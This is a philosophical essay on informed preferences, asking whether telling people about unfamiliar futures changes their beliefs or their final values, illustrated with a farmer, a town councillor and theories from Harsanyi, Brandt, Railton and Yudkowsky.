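# Whether people can be informed about many possible futures without changing their values

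## The question and the terms it needs

An informed preference is what a person would prefer if they had the relevant facts and reasoned without error. Philosophers use the idea to explain what is good for someone, doctors rely on something close to it when they seek consent, and some AI researchers have proposed it as a target for AI systems. The idea appeals partly because people often want things by mistake. Loeb (1995) gives the example of someone who wants to see a man hanged but stops wanting it on learning that he is the defence attorney and not the accused, and nobody would insist that the earlier desire should count.

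That case is easy because one fact corrects one mistake without changing what the person cares about. Many questions about the future are harder. Someone who has never considered a possible society cannot judge it until somebody describes it to them, and the description may change what they care about as well as what they know. If they answer before hearing it, they may be judging something quite unlike the society proposed, but an answer given afterwards may come from values that the description helped to produce. The problem is whether anyone can inform people about many possible futures and still find out what they would want given the values they started with.

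### The farmer

Suppose an interviewer asks a farmer whether society should aim for people to live several centuries. He is sixty-one, works land his grandparents worked, goes to church every week and believes God decides how long each person lives. The question is new to him. He says no, and when the interviewer presses him, he adds that two hundred years in a nursing home wouldn't be good for anyone.

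The farmer's answer isn't worth much unless he hears what such a society might be like, including whether people would spend the extra centuries fit or frail, how many children they would have if hardly anyone died, who would get the farm and when if father and grandfather were both still ploughing it, and what the churches would teach about death. Long-lived societies could differ in many ways, so the interviewer must also choose which ones to describe. Suppose the interviewer does a decent job of this over several evenings, and the farmer changes his answer to yes.

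Most simply, a belief of his may have changed. He used to think that a long life meant a long decline, and he now thinks that treatments for ageing would probably keep people fit for most of their lives. He could be right or wrong about this, and evidence can help show which.

His opposition to long lives may have been an instrumental preference, which is a preference for or against something because of what one believes it leads to. So far as he opposed long lives because he believed they would bring long frailty, the new belief weakens his opposition, even though he minds frailty as much as before.

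A final value is something a person cares about for its own sake, together with the weight they give it against other such things. Suppose the farmer has three: health, the company of his family, and accepting the lifespan God appoints. If he still cares about all three but starts to give family more weight than accepting that lifespan, his final values have changed.

The term "preference change" covers both sides of this distinction, which philosophers draw under various names. The 2009 edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences separates models in which a change of belief alters a person's preferences from models in which the person's basic evaluations change. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) connects each kind of change with a different sort of learning. New beliefs about what is true alter what people find valuable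 as a means, while discovering what they experience as pleasant or unpleasant may alter what they value for its own sake.

### Two routes to the same answer

Some arithmetic shows why the farmer's new answer does not reveal which of these things happened. Standard decision theory scores an option by taking each way it could turn out, multiplying its value by its probability, and adding up the results:

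score = Σ P(s) × V(s), with V(s) = Σ wᵢ × xᵢ(s)

Here s is a way things could turn out, P(s) is the probability the farmer gives it, xᵢ(s) is how much better or worse it is than today's society on his i-th final value, so today scores zero, and wᵢ is the weight of that value. Suppose aiming at long lives has two possible results, long health and long frailty. Long health scores +2 on health, +1 on family and −1 on accepting the appointed span. Long frailty scores −3 on health and the same as long health on the other two. All the numbers are invented.

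| | Before the informing | After, with new beliefs only | After, with new weights only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of long health | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Weight of health | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Weight of family | 5 | 5 | 30 |
| Weight of the appointed span | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Value of long health | 15 | 15 | 40 |
| Value of long frailty | −35 | −35 | −10 |
| Score of aiming at long lives | −20 | +5 | +5 |

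The farmer with new beliefs and the farmer with new weights both say yes, and with the same strength. An interviewer who records only answers cannot tell them apart. One partial check is to take the information back. If the interviewer returns and admits that the medical evidence was bad, the probability of long health falls to 0.3 again, and the farmer whose beliefs alone had moved goes back to −20 and says no. The farmer who came to care more about family stays at +5. (The check is imperfect, since people do not unlearn things cleanly and the new weight may itself rest on some belief that nobody thought to ask about.)

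Learning a fact can change a person's final values as well as his views about how to achieve them. Suppose that one evening the farmer hears a description of six generations around a table, which reminds him of a son he lost, and from then on family matters more to him. This is a change in his final values, because he has not worked out that long lives serve something he already wanted.

A preference that starts as instrumental can also come to be held for its own sake. The philosopher Richard Brandt described a rich man who had acquired an aversion to luxury goods during a childhood of poverty. Brandt thought the man could overcome it by telling himself firmly, perhaps repeatedly, that his situation had changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the critics' reply. If the man avoids luxuries because he believes he might run out of money, correcting the belief will remove the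 aversion, but the fault then lay in the belief. If the aversion has become a trait of his, he can agree that he can afford anything and still dislike luxuries, and it is not clear that he is being irrational. The farmer's opposition to long lives may likewise have begun as a worry about nursing homes and become something he holds to whatever the medical evidence, in which case facts about ageing will not change it.

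The additive formula is a simplification. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a single utility number cannot represent values that a person cannot trade off against one another. The farmer may have no settled rate at which family makes up for disobeying God. If so, there is no exact weight to compare before and after, only the comparisons he was already willing to make.

### Strict and endorsed preservation

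"Keeping someone's values intact" can mean two things, and arguments about informing people often switch between them. Under strict preservation, a person's final values have the same weights after the person is informed as before. Under endorsed preservation, final values may change, but only in ways that the person accepts by some stated test. These are working terms for this report, not established terms in the literature. In the table, the farmer with new beliefs satisfies strict preservation. The farmer with new weights does not, and whether he satisfies endorsed preservation depends on the test.

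Strict preservation is clear, but it rules out changes that people seek. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention practising an art form to appreciate it better, and adopting a new way of life. Someone who does either on purpose ends up with different final values and may be glad of it. Value drift, by contrast, is a change in final values over time that the person did not choose and may not endorse. Endorsed preservation is meant to allow the deliberate changes but not value drift.

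The difficulty with this approach is deciding when the farmer must approve of the change. If he must approve beforehand, he judges with his old weights and may refuse a change he would later be thankful for. If he judges afterwards, he uses his new weights and will approve of any sufficiently thorough conversion, however it came about. Requiring his approval at both times avoids both problems but allows very few changes.

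Both definitions are hard to apply to religious values. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* asks how far human values converge when people learn new facts, and notes that almost nobody values the will of Zeus any more, presumably because people learned that Zeus does not exist. It is unclear whether those people lost a final value or only a belief. Suppose the farmer studies biology for several evenings and stops believing that God decides how long anyone lives. If he cared about living out his appointed lifespan because obedience leads to salvation, he has lost the reason for an instrumental preference. If he cared about obeying God for its own sake, he may value obedience as much as ever but find that there is no longer anything to obey. Under the definition, his values are then strictly preserved, though an observer might say they had changed. The survey raises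 the same puzzle, without resolving it, about a machine that is built to maximise the number of souls that reach heaven and then discovers that there are no souls.

### Where the question arises

The problem first arose in theories of well-being. The entry *Wellbeing, welfare, utility and quality of life* in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick the idea that well-being is the fulfilment of informed desires, since people can get what they actually desire and be worse off. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, distinguishes three versions of the view that a person does well when their preferences are satisfied. The preferences that count may be those the person happens to have, those they can form with accurate information and careful judgement, or those they would have with complete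 information and unlimited cognitive abilities. The farmer's original "no" stands under the first version. Under the third, the preferences that count are those of a being the farmer could not become after any number of evenings. Fumagalli defends the second version and allows the amount of information required to vary with the person and the choice. It is easy to say when someone knows enough to choose dinner, but hard to say when they know enough to choose a society of three-hundred-year-olds.

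Some philosophers appeal to an ideal advisor, a fully informed version of the person who says what they would want their actual self to want. Loeb quotes the best-known statement, by Peter Railton, on which a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he contemplated his present situation "fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances". The advisor need not want for the farmer what he would want for himself. But the farmer's good still depends on the wishes of someone who knows much more than the farmer, and if learning so much changes a person's final values, those wishes may express values that the farmer does not have. Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that identifying well-being with fully informed preferences is unworkable. Murphy (1999) asks whether a desire theory of well-being needs to appeal to better-informed desires.

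In medicine, patients face this problem under a deadline. A surgeon must describe life after an operation to a patient who has never lived it, sometimes using a decision aid (a leaflet or video that lays out the options), and the patient must then consent or refuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists surgical treatments, along with careers, homes and partnerships, among the important or unfamiliar matters on which people have to construct their preferences instead of recalling ones they already have. People form constructed preferences while answering the question, and time pressure and the framing of the options can affect them.

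In a public consultation, this difficulty arises with every participant. The organisers of a citizens' assembly brief its members, usually over several days, before asking for recommendations. The briefing is meant to leave the members knowing more than the public they represent. If their final values have also changed, they no longer represent that public in quite the way the organisers intended.

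Proposals to guide AI systems by informed preferences raise the problem on a larger scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe systems that would aim at what a user would prefer if better informed, or would come to want after thinking harder. Coherent extrapolated volition, which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, is based on what humanity as a whole would endorse on reflection. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard informed preferences as a partial solution. Informed preferences give guidance when people learn facts or reason better, but not when values change through drift, choice or adaptation to an oppressive environment, because the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones. They add that relying on the user's current preferences is also risky, because a system that optimises for those preferences may shift or manipulate them.

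### Four answers and five disputes

One answer is that information changes only means, so the farmer keeps his ends and revises his beliefs about what serves them. Another is that informed change is correction, so what the farmer wants once he has the facts is a better guide to his good than what he wanted before. Some philosophers object that full information, the idealised state of knowing everything relevant about every option, including what living it is like, would change the farmer so much that his informed self could not speak for his actual self. Others, drawing on the psychology of choice, hold that people partly form their values while they are being informed, so on some questions the farmer had no existing answer for the interviewer to preserve or disturb.

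These answers differ on whether learning changes people's opinions about policies or the final values underlying those opinions. An experiment that measures only opinions about policies provides little evidence about final values.

They also differ on whether a description can replace experience. The interviewer can tell the farmer about being two hundred and forty years old, but cannot let him try it. If the farmer can only know what such a life is like by living it, the evenings of talk leave out something he needs.

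The farmer also cannot hear about every possible outcome in a few evenings, because long-lived societies vary in their birth rates, inheritance laws, religions and much else. The order in which he hears about the outcomes may matter too. If hearing about the frail society first would leave him with different values than hearing about the healthy one first, his values show path dependence, and it is unclear which set of values the interviewer should report.

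Facts alone will not settle the dispute about which changes are losses. Suppose the farmer comes out of the interviews caring less about the appointed span and more about his grandchildren. His daughter may think he has grown, and his priest may think he has lost something, even if they agree on every detail of what happened.

The remaining dispute is about who does the informing. A neighbour, a health ministry, a company that sells the treatment and an AI system would each describe different societies and emphasize different details. The farmer, who has never considered the question before, would have trouble noticing what they left out.

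## The view that information changes means and leaves ends alone

The most reassuring answer to the farmer's problem is that he has little to fear from the interviewer, because a change in his beliefs may lead him to favour quite different policies without changing what he wants from them.

Expected utility theory, the scoring method applied to the farmer's choice, makes this answer precise. When evidence arrives, a rational agent revises the probabilities by Bayes' rule. The theory has no corresponding rule for revising utilities, the values that the probabilities multiply, and these stay the same.

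### A plant beside a river

Suppose a town councillor must vote on whether a company may build a plant beside a river. The jobs are worth 6 to her, a clean river is worth 10, and a polluted one is worth nothing. If the town refuses the plant, the river certainly stays clean. With p as the chance that the plant pollutes, the two options score:

building = 6 + 10(1 − p)

not building = 10

At first she puts p at 0.2, so she prefers building, which scores 14 against 10. Then an engineer reports that similar plants have leaked, and she raises p to 0.7. (Bayes' rule supports this increase only if the report is about nine times as likely when the plant would pollute as when it would not.) Building now scores 9 against 10, so her preference reverses even though her values have not changed.

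*The kinematics of belief and desire* (Bradley 2007) models preference changes that come from changes in belief. The model depends on conditional preferences staying the same. The councillor's conditional preferences are how she ranks the options if some fact holds. If the plant pollutes, she would rather not have it, 10 to 6, and if it doesn't, she would rather have it, 16 to 10. These rankings are the same before and after the engineer's report, which changes only how likely she thinks the plant is to pollute.

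This view explains many political disagreements well. Two councillors who care equally about jobs and rivers can vote against each other for years over a plant, and an inspection of it might lead them to agree.

The mathematics does not prove that people work like this, however. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe the theorems behind the theory, the most famous of which is due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If someone's preferences obey certain axioms, a utility function can represent them. But the theorem applies to the preferences a person has at one time. If the councillor had different preferences next year, and those also obeyed the axioms, she would simply have a different utility function. That her utilities stay fixed from one year to the next is a further assumption. Dietrich and List (2011), in *A model of non-informational preference change*, observe that on standard models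 of rational choice there is no genuine preference change at all, because the agent's fundamental preferences are fixed from the start. (The theory also needs a list of outcomes to attach probabilities to, which is awkward for people hearing of some outcomes for the first time.)

### Harsanyi's informed preferences

The economist John Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, distinguishes a person's actual preferences, which show in choices and statements, from their informed preferences. Elsewhere he calls roughly the same pair manifest and true preferences. In his example, Ron has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he mistakenly believes it is the best treatment. B would do nothing for him, but medicine A would work, so Ron's actual preference is for B and his informed preference is for A. Harsanyi thinks ethics and welfare economics should use informed preferences.

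Harsanyi does not regard this as overruling people. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood, 2014) quotes his principle of preference autonomy, that in deciding what is good for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". A doctor who persuades Ron to take A is helping him get well, which is what Ron wanted all along.

Ron's case is easy because nobody wants a medicine for its own sake. Heathwood considers a man who craves a slice of cherry pie and does not know that he has become severely allergic to cherries. He wants the pie for itself, so his mistake is not about means, but Heathwood argues that the facts need not remove this end. Eating the pie would still be good in itself for the man, but it would frustrate many of his other desires, such as not being sick and going on a hike. On this account he can learn about the allergy and refuse the pie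 while wanting it as much as ever, which is what someone who thinks that information leaves ends alone should say about him.

Harsanyi's own theory goes further than this view allows. He reads the philosopher David Hume as restricting reason to finding means to ends set by our passions. Harsanyi replies that desires themselves depend on factual assumptions, and that reason can also suggest ends worth pursuing. For instance, someone choosing between two concerts makes assumptions about how good the music will be and whether friends will be there. A defender of fixed ends can accept this example by saying that the concert-goer valued good music all along and has learned where to hear it.

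This view is harder to reconcile with what Harsanyi calls transmutation, in which a means becomes an end. An engineering student learns mathematics because he needs it for calculations, then becomes interested in it for its own sake as he gets to know it better. A lonely man sets out to make friends for his own benefit and ends up caring about them. Harsanyi thinks such changes can make lives more meaningful, although he warns that money-making can grow in the same way until it pushes out better things. The student's case is the troublesome one for this view because he acquired a new end while learning something.

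### Stigler and Becker on stable tastes

*De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (Stigler and Becker, 1977) makes a bold case for fixed ends. It compares tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. It argues that when behaviour changes, economists should look for a change in prices or incomes before concluding that people want different things.

To make this work, they distinguish what people buy from what people ultimately want. Households buy goods and combine them with time, skill and knowledge to produce "commodities" such as health, prestige or the appreciation of music. Nobody sells these commodities, but each has a shadow price, which is what it costs the household to produce one more unit. For an advertised good, the shadow price is the good's market price divided by the amount of the commodity the buyer believes it will yield. Suppose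 a bracelet costs 60 and a woman believes it will bring her two units of prestige, at 30 each. If an advertisement persuades her that it will bring three, each unit costs her 20, and she wants the bracelet more although her taste for prestige has not changed.

Stigler and Becker treat music similarly. The economist Alfred Marshall wrote that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. They say instead that he has become a more skilled listener. He gets more appreciation from an hour of listening than he used to, and because the same amount of appreciation now takes less time, he consumes more of it.

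The bracelet example shows that fixed tastes offer little protection from manipulation. Stigler and Becker say explicitly that the buyer's belief may be incorrect. An advertiser who can shape people's beliefs can change their choices without changing their ends, and the farmer's interviewer could do the same.

Stigler and Becker say that their thesis that tastes are stable cannot be proved directly and that economists should judge it by its results. Their main complaint about explaining behaviour by changes of taste is that it allows "endless degrees of freedom", since one can explain any behaviour by saying that people now want something else. This is a reasonable complaint, but the commodities are flexible too. One could say that the engineering student always wanted intellectual enjoyment and has become better at producing it from mathematics, or that the farmer who came to care more about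 his family always wanted to belong to something. With enough ingenuity, one can redescribe every new end as a new means to some deeper one. Informing people would then never change their final values, but only because nothing could count as such a change.

The claim that tastes are the same in everyone is easier to test. In a field experiment that borrows the older paper's title, *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Dasgupta, Gangadharan and colleagues (2014) measured people's attitudes to risk, competitiveness and confidence. They found considerable differences between individuals. Stigler and Becker might trace these to differences in experience and skill. In any case, differences between people don't show that anyone's tastes change.

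### Two explanations for one vote

If the councillor had never heard from the engineer, p would have stayed at 0.2. But a week by the river with her children could have made a clean river worth 35 to her instead of 10. Building would then have scored 6 + 35 × 0.8 = 34 and not building 35, so she would have voted no by one point, the same margin as when the engineer alarmed her.

A councillor votes to build whenever p × R is less than 6, where p is the probability she gives to pollution and R is what the river is worth to her. The alarmed councillor has 0.7 × 10 = 7, and the one who spent a week by the river has 0.2 × 35 = 7. A councillor who gave pollution a probability of only 0.1 but valued the river at 70 would also have 7, so all three would vote against building. Because the vote depends on the product, nobody can work out p and R from it. Economists call this an identification problem,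 and the farmer's interviewer had it too.

Watching her make other choices would help if she is consistent. Someone could offer her a bet that pays a small prize if the plant pollutes, and the amount she would pay for it would indicate p. Inferring her beliefs this way assumes that she bets sensibly and would enjoy the prize as much whether the river was polluted or clean.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows how much depends on that assumption. It concerns inverse reinforcement learning, in which a computer program observes what a person does and tries to infer a reward function, a numerical statement of what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann divide the person into a reward function and a "planner", which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and errors. The program sees only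 the actions. They prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The proof is short, because one can always choose a planner that ignores the reward function and produces the observed behaviour. More observation would not help, since they assume that the program already knows what the person would do in every situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out absurd ones, because some of those are about as simple as any. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would generate the planner and the reward function. In the councillor's case, one absurd explanation is that she wants nothing and votes by fixed routine. Another is that she wants only to perform whatever action she is performing, and a third is that she wants the opposite of everything she does and reliably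 fails to get it. Any sensible account of her, with ordinary wants and mistakes, also has a counterpart of similar simplicity in which both the wants and the planner are reversed. They argue less formally that the sensible account is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strong each of her biases is in each situation.

They conclude that anyone inferring preferences needs "normative assumptions" that observation alone cannot supply, about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. Humans evidently share such assumptions, since they often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being foolish. Their result means that neither side in the dispute about informing people can win by pointing to how people vote afterwards.

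### Measuring beliefs separately

The obvious reply is to ask the councillor what she believes. The questions below would distinguish the two councillors if both understand them and answer honestly.

| Question | If only her belief has moved (p = 0.7, river worth 10) | If only her value has moved (p = 0.2, river worth 35) |
|---|---|---|
| Would you build the plant? | No, 9 to 10 | No, 34 to 35 |
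| How likely is the plant to pollute? | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Would you build it if the chance of pollution were 0.2? | Yes, 14 to 10 | No, 34 to 35 |
| Would you build it if it were certain to pollute but brought jobs worth 12? | Yes, 12 to 10 | No, 12 to 35 |

Survey experiments that measure beliefs and policy views separately rely on the same idea as the second question. The last two questions test the conditional preferences that Bradley's model holds fixed.

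This does not refute Armstrong and Mindermann, because answering a question is itself behaviour, and someone has to assume that the answers mean what they appear to mean. That assumption seems modest, since every conversation depends on it. More practically, they note that people's assessments of their own values vary with things as trivial as the order of the questions. If the councillor's figure for the river rises from 10 to 12 between two interviews, that may be only because the interviewer asked about rivers first. Asking people the same questions twice, with no new information in between, would show how much change of that kind to expect.

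### The will of Zeus

Some values presuppose facts, and for these even honest answers about belief may not be enough. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* uses the lost worship of Zeus as its example. The survey comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies.

Suppose a Greek who sacrifices an ox every year becomes convinced that there is no Zeus. If he did it to get rain, he has corrected a mistake about means, as Ron did. If he cared about obeying Zeus for its own sake, we would have to ask him whether obedience would matter if Zeus did exist. He still has the value if he says it would matter as much as ever, and has lost it if he says it would no longer matter to him. He would behave the same way in either case. In the councillor's terms, his p is now zero, which makes the product zero whatever the weight,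 so neither his sacrifices nor an accurate measurement of his beliefs can reveal the weight. Only his answer to the hypothetical question could, and it is hard to know how much to trust a man's report of how he would feel about a god he no longer believes in.

He may also reinterpret the value. Greeks held that Zeus protected guests and strangers, and the man might decide that he had really cared about kindness to strangers. This could be a discovery about himself, or it could be a case of Harsanyi's transmutation, in which he was kind to strangers to please Zeus and now values the kindness for itself. Another worshipper with the same original values might settle on keeping oaths, which Zeus also guarded, or on respect for his father's customs. The old weights don't determine which of them is right. The survey calls this an "ontological crisis", in which an agent's preferences rest on a picture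 of the world that turns out to be wrong and the agent has to redefine them.

The defender of fixed ends can account for the Zeus case by saying that the worshipper's utilities are unchanged but no longer have any effect. This is consistent, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know what the worshipper would now like to happen.

The example is also weaker historical evidence than it looks. The survey only presumes that learning the facts caused the change in values. Many worshippers took up another god under pressure from neighbours and eventually from the law, and their grandchildren never held the original value. Nobody compared a person's values before and after they learned the facts.

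### What would count against the view

The clearest evidence against this view would be someone whose preference reversed while their relevant beliefs hardly changed. Those beliefs include more than the fact in the briefing. Bradley (2009), in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, compares three models: one in which only a person's information changes, one in which their prior beliefs can also change, and one in which their fundamental desires can change too. If the councillor's vote shifts more than the engineer's report can explain, she may have stopped trusting the company's engineers in general, which is still a change of belief. A changed preference counts against the view only if explaining it requires the third model.

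A change in conditional preferences would be more direct evidence. If the councillor would once have accepted pollution that was certain to occur in exchange for jobs worth 12, but refuses after the briefing, her estimate of the risk cannot be the reason. The test requires her to have had a settled answer before the briefing. Grüne-Yanoff, in *Preference change and conservatism*, criticises Bradley's Bayesian model for ignoring incompleteness in people's preferences, and the gaps may be large on unfamiliar questions.

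It would also count against the view if two briefings with the same facts had different effects because one was more vivid. In Dietrich and List's model of how this could happen, each option has many features, but only some of them motivate the agent at a given time, so her preferences can change when different features start to motivate her. The councillor has always known that children swim in the river. If a speaker dwells on this fact and she changes her vote while her estimate of the risk stays at 0.2, she has not learned anything new about the plant.

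For all these tests, the investigator must state in advance what the person's ends are. Otherwise a defender of this view can always propose a deeper end that stayed the same, as Stigler and Becker's method allows.

Evidence for the view is easier to find and easier to overrate. Suppose the engineer's report raises the councillor's p to 0.7 and, by dwelling on the damage elsewhere, also raises the worth of a clean river to her from 10 to 12. Building is now worth 9.6 to her and not building is worth 12, so she votes against it. Her new belief would have reversed her vote even if a clean river were still worth 10 to her. A study that compared only her beliefs and votes could therefore explain the reversal by her belief alone, and would miss the change in what the river is worth to her.

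## The view that informed change is correction

Suppose the engineer's stories of damage elsewhere raise how much the councillor values a clean river from 10 to 12. Many philosophers would say that she had only a vague idea of what a polluted river is like when her figure was 10, and that 12 is the better figure because she reached it knowing more.

People who take this view reject strict preservation, because preserving a person's old values would also preserve any mistakes that went into them. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who is desperate to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. He also imagines that he has no desire for pineapple but would love it if he tasted it. In both cases the informed desire seems a better guide than the actual one, because the marriage would not benefit the woman and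 the pineapple probably would benefit him.

Philosophers call the step from actual desires to informed ones idealisation. They have proposed several ways to do it, which can give different results for the same person.

### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed a procedure for assessing desires that he called "cognitive psychotherapy". The person repeatedly brings to mind the available facts that would affect a desire if they thought about them, as vividly as possible and at the times when those facts matter. Available facts are those that current science accepts or public evidence supports. Nobody may influence the process through praise, threats, loaded language or personal prestige. A desire is rational if it would survive this procedure and irrational if it would not.

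The repetition comes from the psychology of conditioning. Brandt thought that people acquire many desires and aversions by association, and that an association weakens when someone repeatedly encounters one part of it without the other. Hearing a fact once may therefore leave even a defective desire unchanged. The usual defects on his list were false beliefs, attitudes absorbed from other people without any test in experience, generalisations from untypical examples, and cravings or aversions that began in early deprivation, such as the rich man's horror of luxuries.

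Brandt did not say in advance which desires ought to survive. His procedure is therefore fair to odd tastes, but it can also remove a desire for reasons that have little to do with error. Allan Gibbard gave the example of a civil servant who stays honest partly because he does not dwell on what bribes would buy. If he vividly pictured the villa and the school fees every evening, his honesty might wear away, even though everything he pictured was accurate. His earlier habit of not thinking about them does not seem to have been a mistake.

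### Railton's advisor

In Peter Railton's version, an imagined counterpart gets the information and the actual person stays as he is. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and wants milk because it reminds him of home. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Railton imagines a second Lonnie, "Lonnie-Plus", who has complete and vivid knowledge of Lonnie's body, mind and surroundings and makes no mistakes in reasoning about how to achieve his ends. If Lonnie-Plus were about to be in Lonnie's position, he would want to want clear fluids. On this view, clear fluids are therefore good for Lonnie, whatever he actually wants.

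The account asks what a fully informed person would want his actual self to want, because what he wants for himself may suit only him. Lonnie needs a doctor to tell him what is wrong, for example, but Lonnie-Plus already knows. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) describes an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and the joy of proving theorems. That self's desire to tackle a hard problem has little to do with a good life for the labourer.

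Michael Smith makes the same point with a squash player who has just lost badly. If he were fully rational, he would walk over and shake his opponent's hand. But he is so angry that he would hit his opponent with the racket if he got that close, so his fully rational self would advise him to smile and leave.

### The farmer under both procedures

Suppose a doctor offers the farmer himself yearly injections that would give him another two healthy centuries, and he doesn't want them. He has two reasons. He used to visit his mother in a nursing home every Sunday, and thinking of great age always brings back the smell of the place. He also wants to accept the lifespan God appoints.

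Under Brandt's procedure, he would picture healthy two-hundred-year-olds whenever he thought of the nursing home. His dread would probably fade, since he generalised it from one untypical case. The wish to accept his appointed span is harder to predict. He would have to dwell on facts such as that his church accepts heart surgery, which also lengthens lives, and that he picked up the wish from his grandmother when he was five. By Brandt's test, the wish is irrational if it fades and rational if it survives, in which case he could reasonably refuse the injections.

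Suppose the wish fades and the farmer ends up wanting the treatment. Railton's advisor might still want him to refuse. The advisor has also lost the wish and would take the injections himself, but he is considering a farmer who still has it and would sit in church for two hundred years believing that he had stolen them. The two procedures can also disagree in the other direction. If vivid repetition never cures the farmer's fear of needles, Brandt has to count the fear as rational, though other desires may outweigh it. The advisor can see that the fear would deprive the farmer of two centuries of life to spare him a minute's discomfort a year, and can want him to lose it.

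Brandt judges by what the farmer would want after being changed, while Railton judges by what a changed version of the farmer would want for the actual farmer. Railton shows more respect for who the farmer is now. His test is less useful to an interviewer, though, who could attempt a rough version of Brandt's treatment but cannot consult Railton's advisor.

### Lewis and Yudkowsky

David Lewis's account in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989) requires less knowledge of the informed person. He takes valuing something to be desiring to desire it, so a smoker who craves cigarettes but wishes he didn't does not value them. Something is a value, roughly, if we would value it given the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. As Sobel points out, this requires completely accurate powers of imagination but not knowledge of every true proposition. The farmer would not need to know the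 biochemistry, but he would need to imagine fully both an ordinary Tuesday at the age of 240 and a life that he gave up at eighty because he thought God was calling him.

Lewis thought that people already do something like this when they are unsure whether an option would be good for them. He also allowed that people might respond differently to the same imaginative acquaintance, in which case something could be a value for some and not for others.

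Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition as a goal for a powerful AI system, so it has to cover everyone at once. The system would first work out what each person would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were more the person they wished they were, and had grown up further together with others. It would then act where these extrapolated wishes agree. In the simplest cases, such as Harsanyi's example of Ron and his medicines, it would correct a mistake about how to get what a person wants.

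Yudkowsky knew that most cases would be harder, and named three ways an extrapolation can go badly. The predicted wishes may scatter over many possibilities ("spread"), contradict one another ("muddle"), or be so far from what the person now thinks that nobody could explain them to him ("distance"). The distance is short if the farmer would accept long lives after reading a medical report. But if he would want something he now has no word for after a thousand years of thought, the distance is great, and calling the result his own wish is much harder to justify. Yudkowsky wanted disagreement to block an action more easily than agreement could permit it, so such a system would do very little if informed people disagree about most things.

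### Whether informed people would agree

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith argued that fully rational people would all want the same thing done in a given situation. On his account, a person has reason to do what they would want themselves to do if they were fully rational, which means having no false beliefs, having all the relevant true ones and deliberating correctly. When two people argue about what there is reason to do, each assumes that the other can be wrong, and Smith thought this makes sense only if fully rational people would agree. (Tastes can be part of the situation, so a wine drinker and a beer drinker may have reason to order different drinks.) As evidence, he noted that moral argument tends to produce agreement over time, for instance about slavery. He accepted that if the convergence failed to appear, there would be no such reasons.

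Sobel replied in *Do the Desires of Rational Agents Converge?* (1999) that Smith had not given good grounds for expecting convergence. Suppose the farmer gives obedience to God a weight of 10 and his neighbour gives it none. Each can learn every fact the other knows, and each set of weights is consistent. Removing errors and contradictions will not make their weights converge, so convergence would have to come from some other part of deliberation. Smith believed that people who try to make their desires more unified and coherent will gain some ends and lose others. That is plausible, but two people who start with different desires may end up with different unified sets.

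Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the long-term effects of advanced AI, casts doubt on Smith's historical evidence. People now agree about the value of health, wealth and freedom partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters and someone who thinks that only satisfied preferences matter can both support a hospital. But if each could create exactly the lives they thought best, those lives might look nothing alike. Pressure also produces agreement. The Mormon church gave up polygamy in 1890 after intense pressure from the American government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Modern people also learned their values from the modern world, so it is not surprising that they see history as having moved towards those values.

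The essay compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who leave the same spot and walk ten metres in any direction will still be close together, but after a hundred miles they may be very far apart. This is a useful warning against inferring too much from present agreement, since people have done little reflecting so far. But it doesn't show that they will diverge, because walkers who are all looking for the same river will meet at it even if they start in different counties. Smith and his critics disagree about whether people who reflect are like these walkers or like walkers who choose their directions independently.

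The essay also makes an argument that does not depend on the comparison. Even if everyone became a classical utilitarian and wanted to produce as much happiness as possible, they would still have to decide which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. If no fact independent of people's attitudes makes one answer correct, it is hard to see why they would all choose the same one. They would also have to decide how to reflect, including how far to trust their first intuitions and how much to care about simplicity.

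Forethought does not expect superintelligent advisors to remove the problem, because people with different starting points could ask for different kinds of advice or ignore the advice they got. But the essay is about whether people would agree closely enough to bring about a nearly ideal future, and it assumes that small disagreements could lose most of the value. An interviewer who wants to know whether villagers would accept longer lives could use much rougher agreement.

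A lack of convergence would undermine Smith's account of reasons and leave Yudkowsky's system with little to act on. Brandt and Railton could accept it, since they can say that the farmer and his neighbour each corrected their own desires and ended up with different ones.

### Enoch's watch

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asks why anyone should correct desires. Someone who wants to know the time has reason to check that their watch has a good battery and a clean mechanism, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a dying battery could not make the watch wrong, and accuracy would be no reason to replace the battery.

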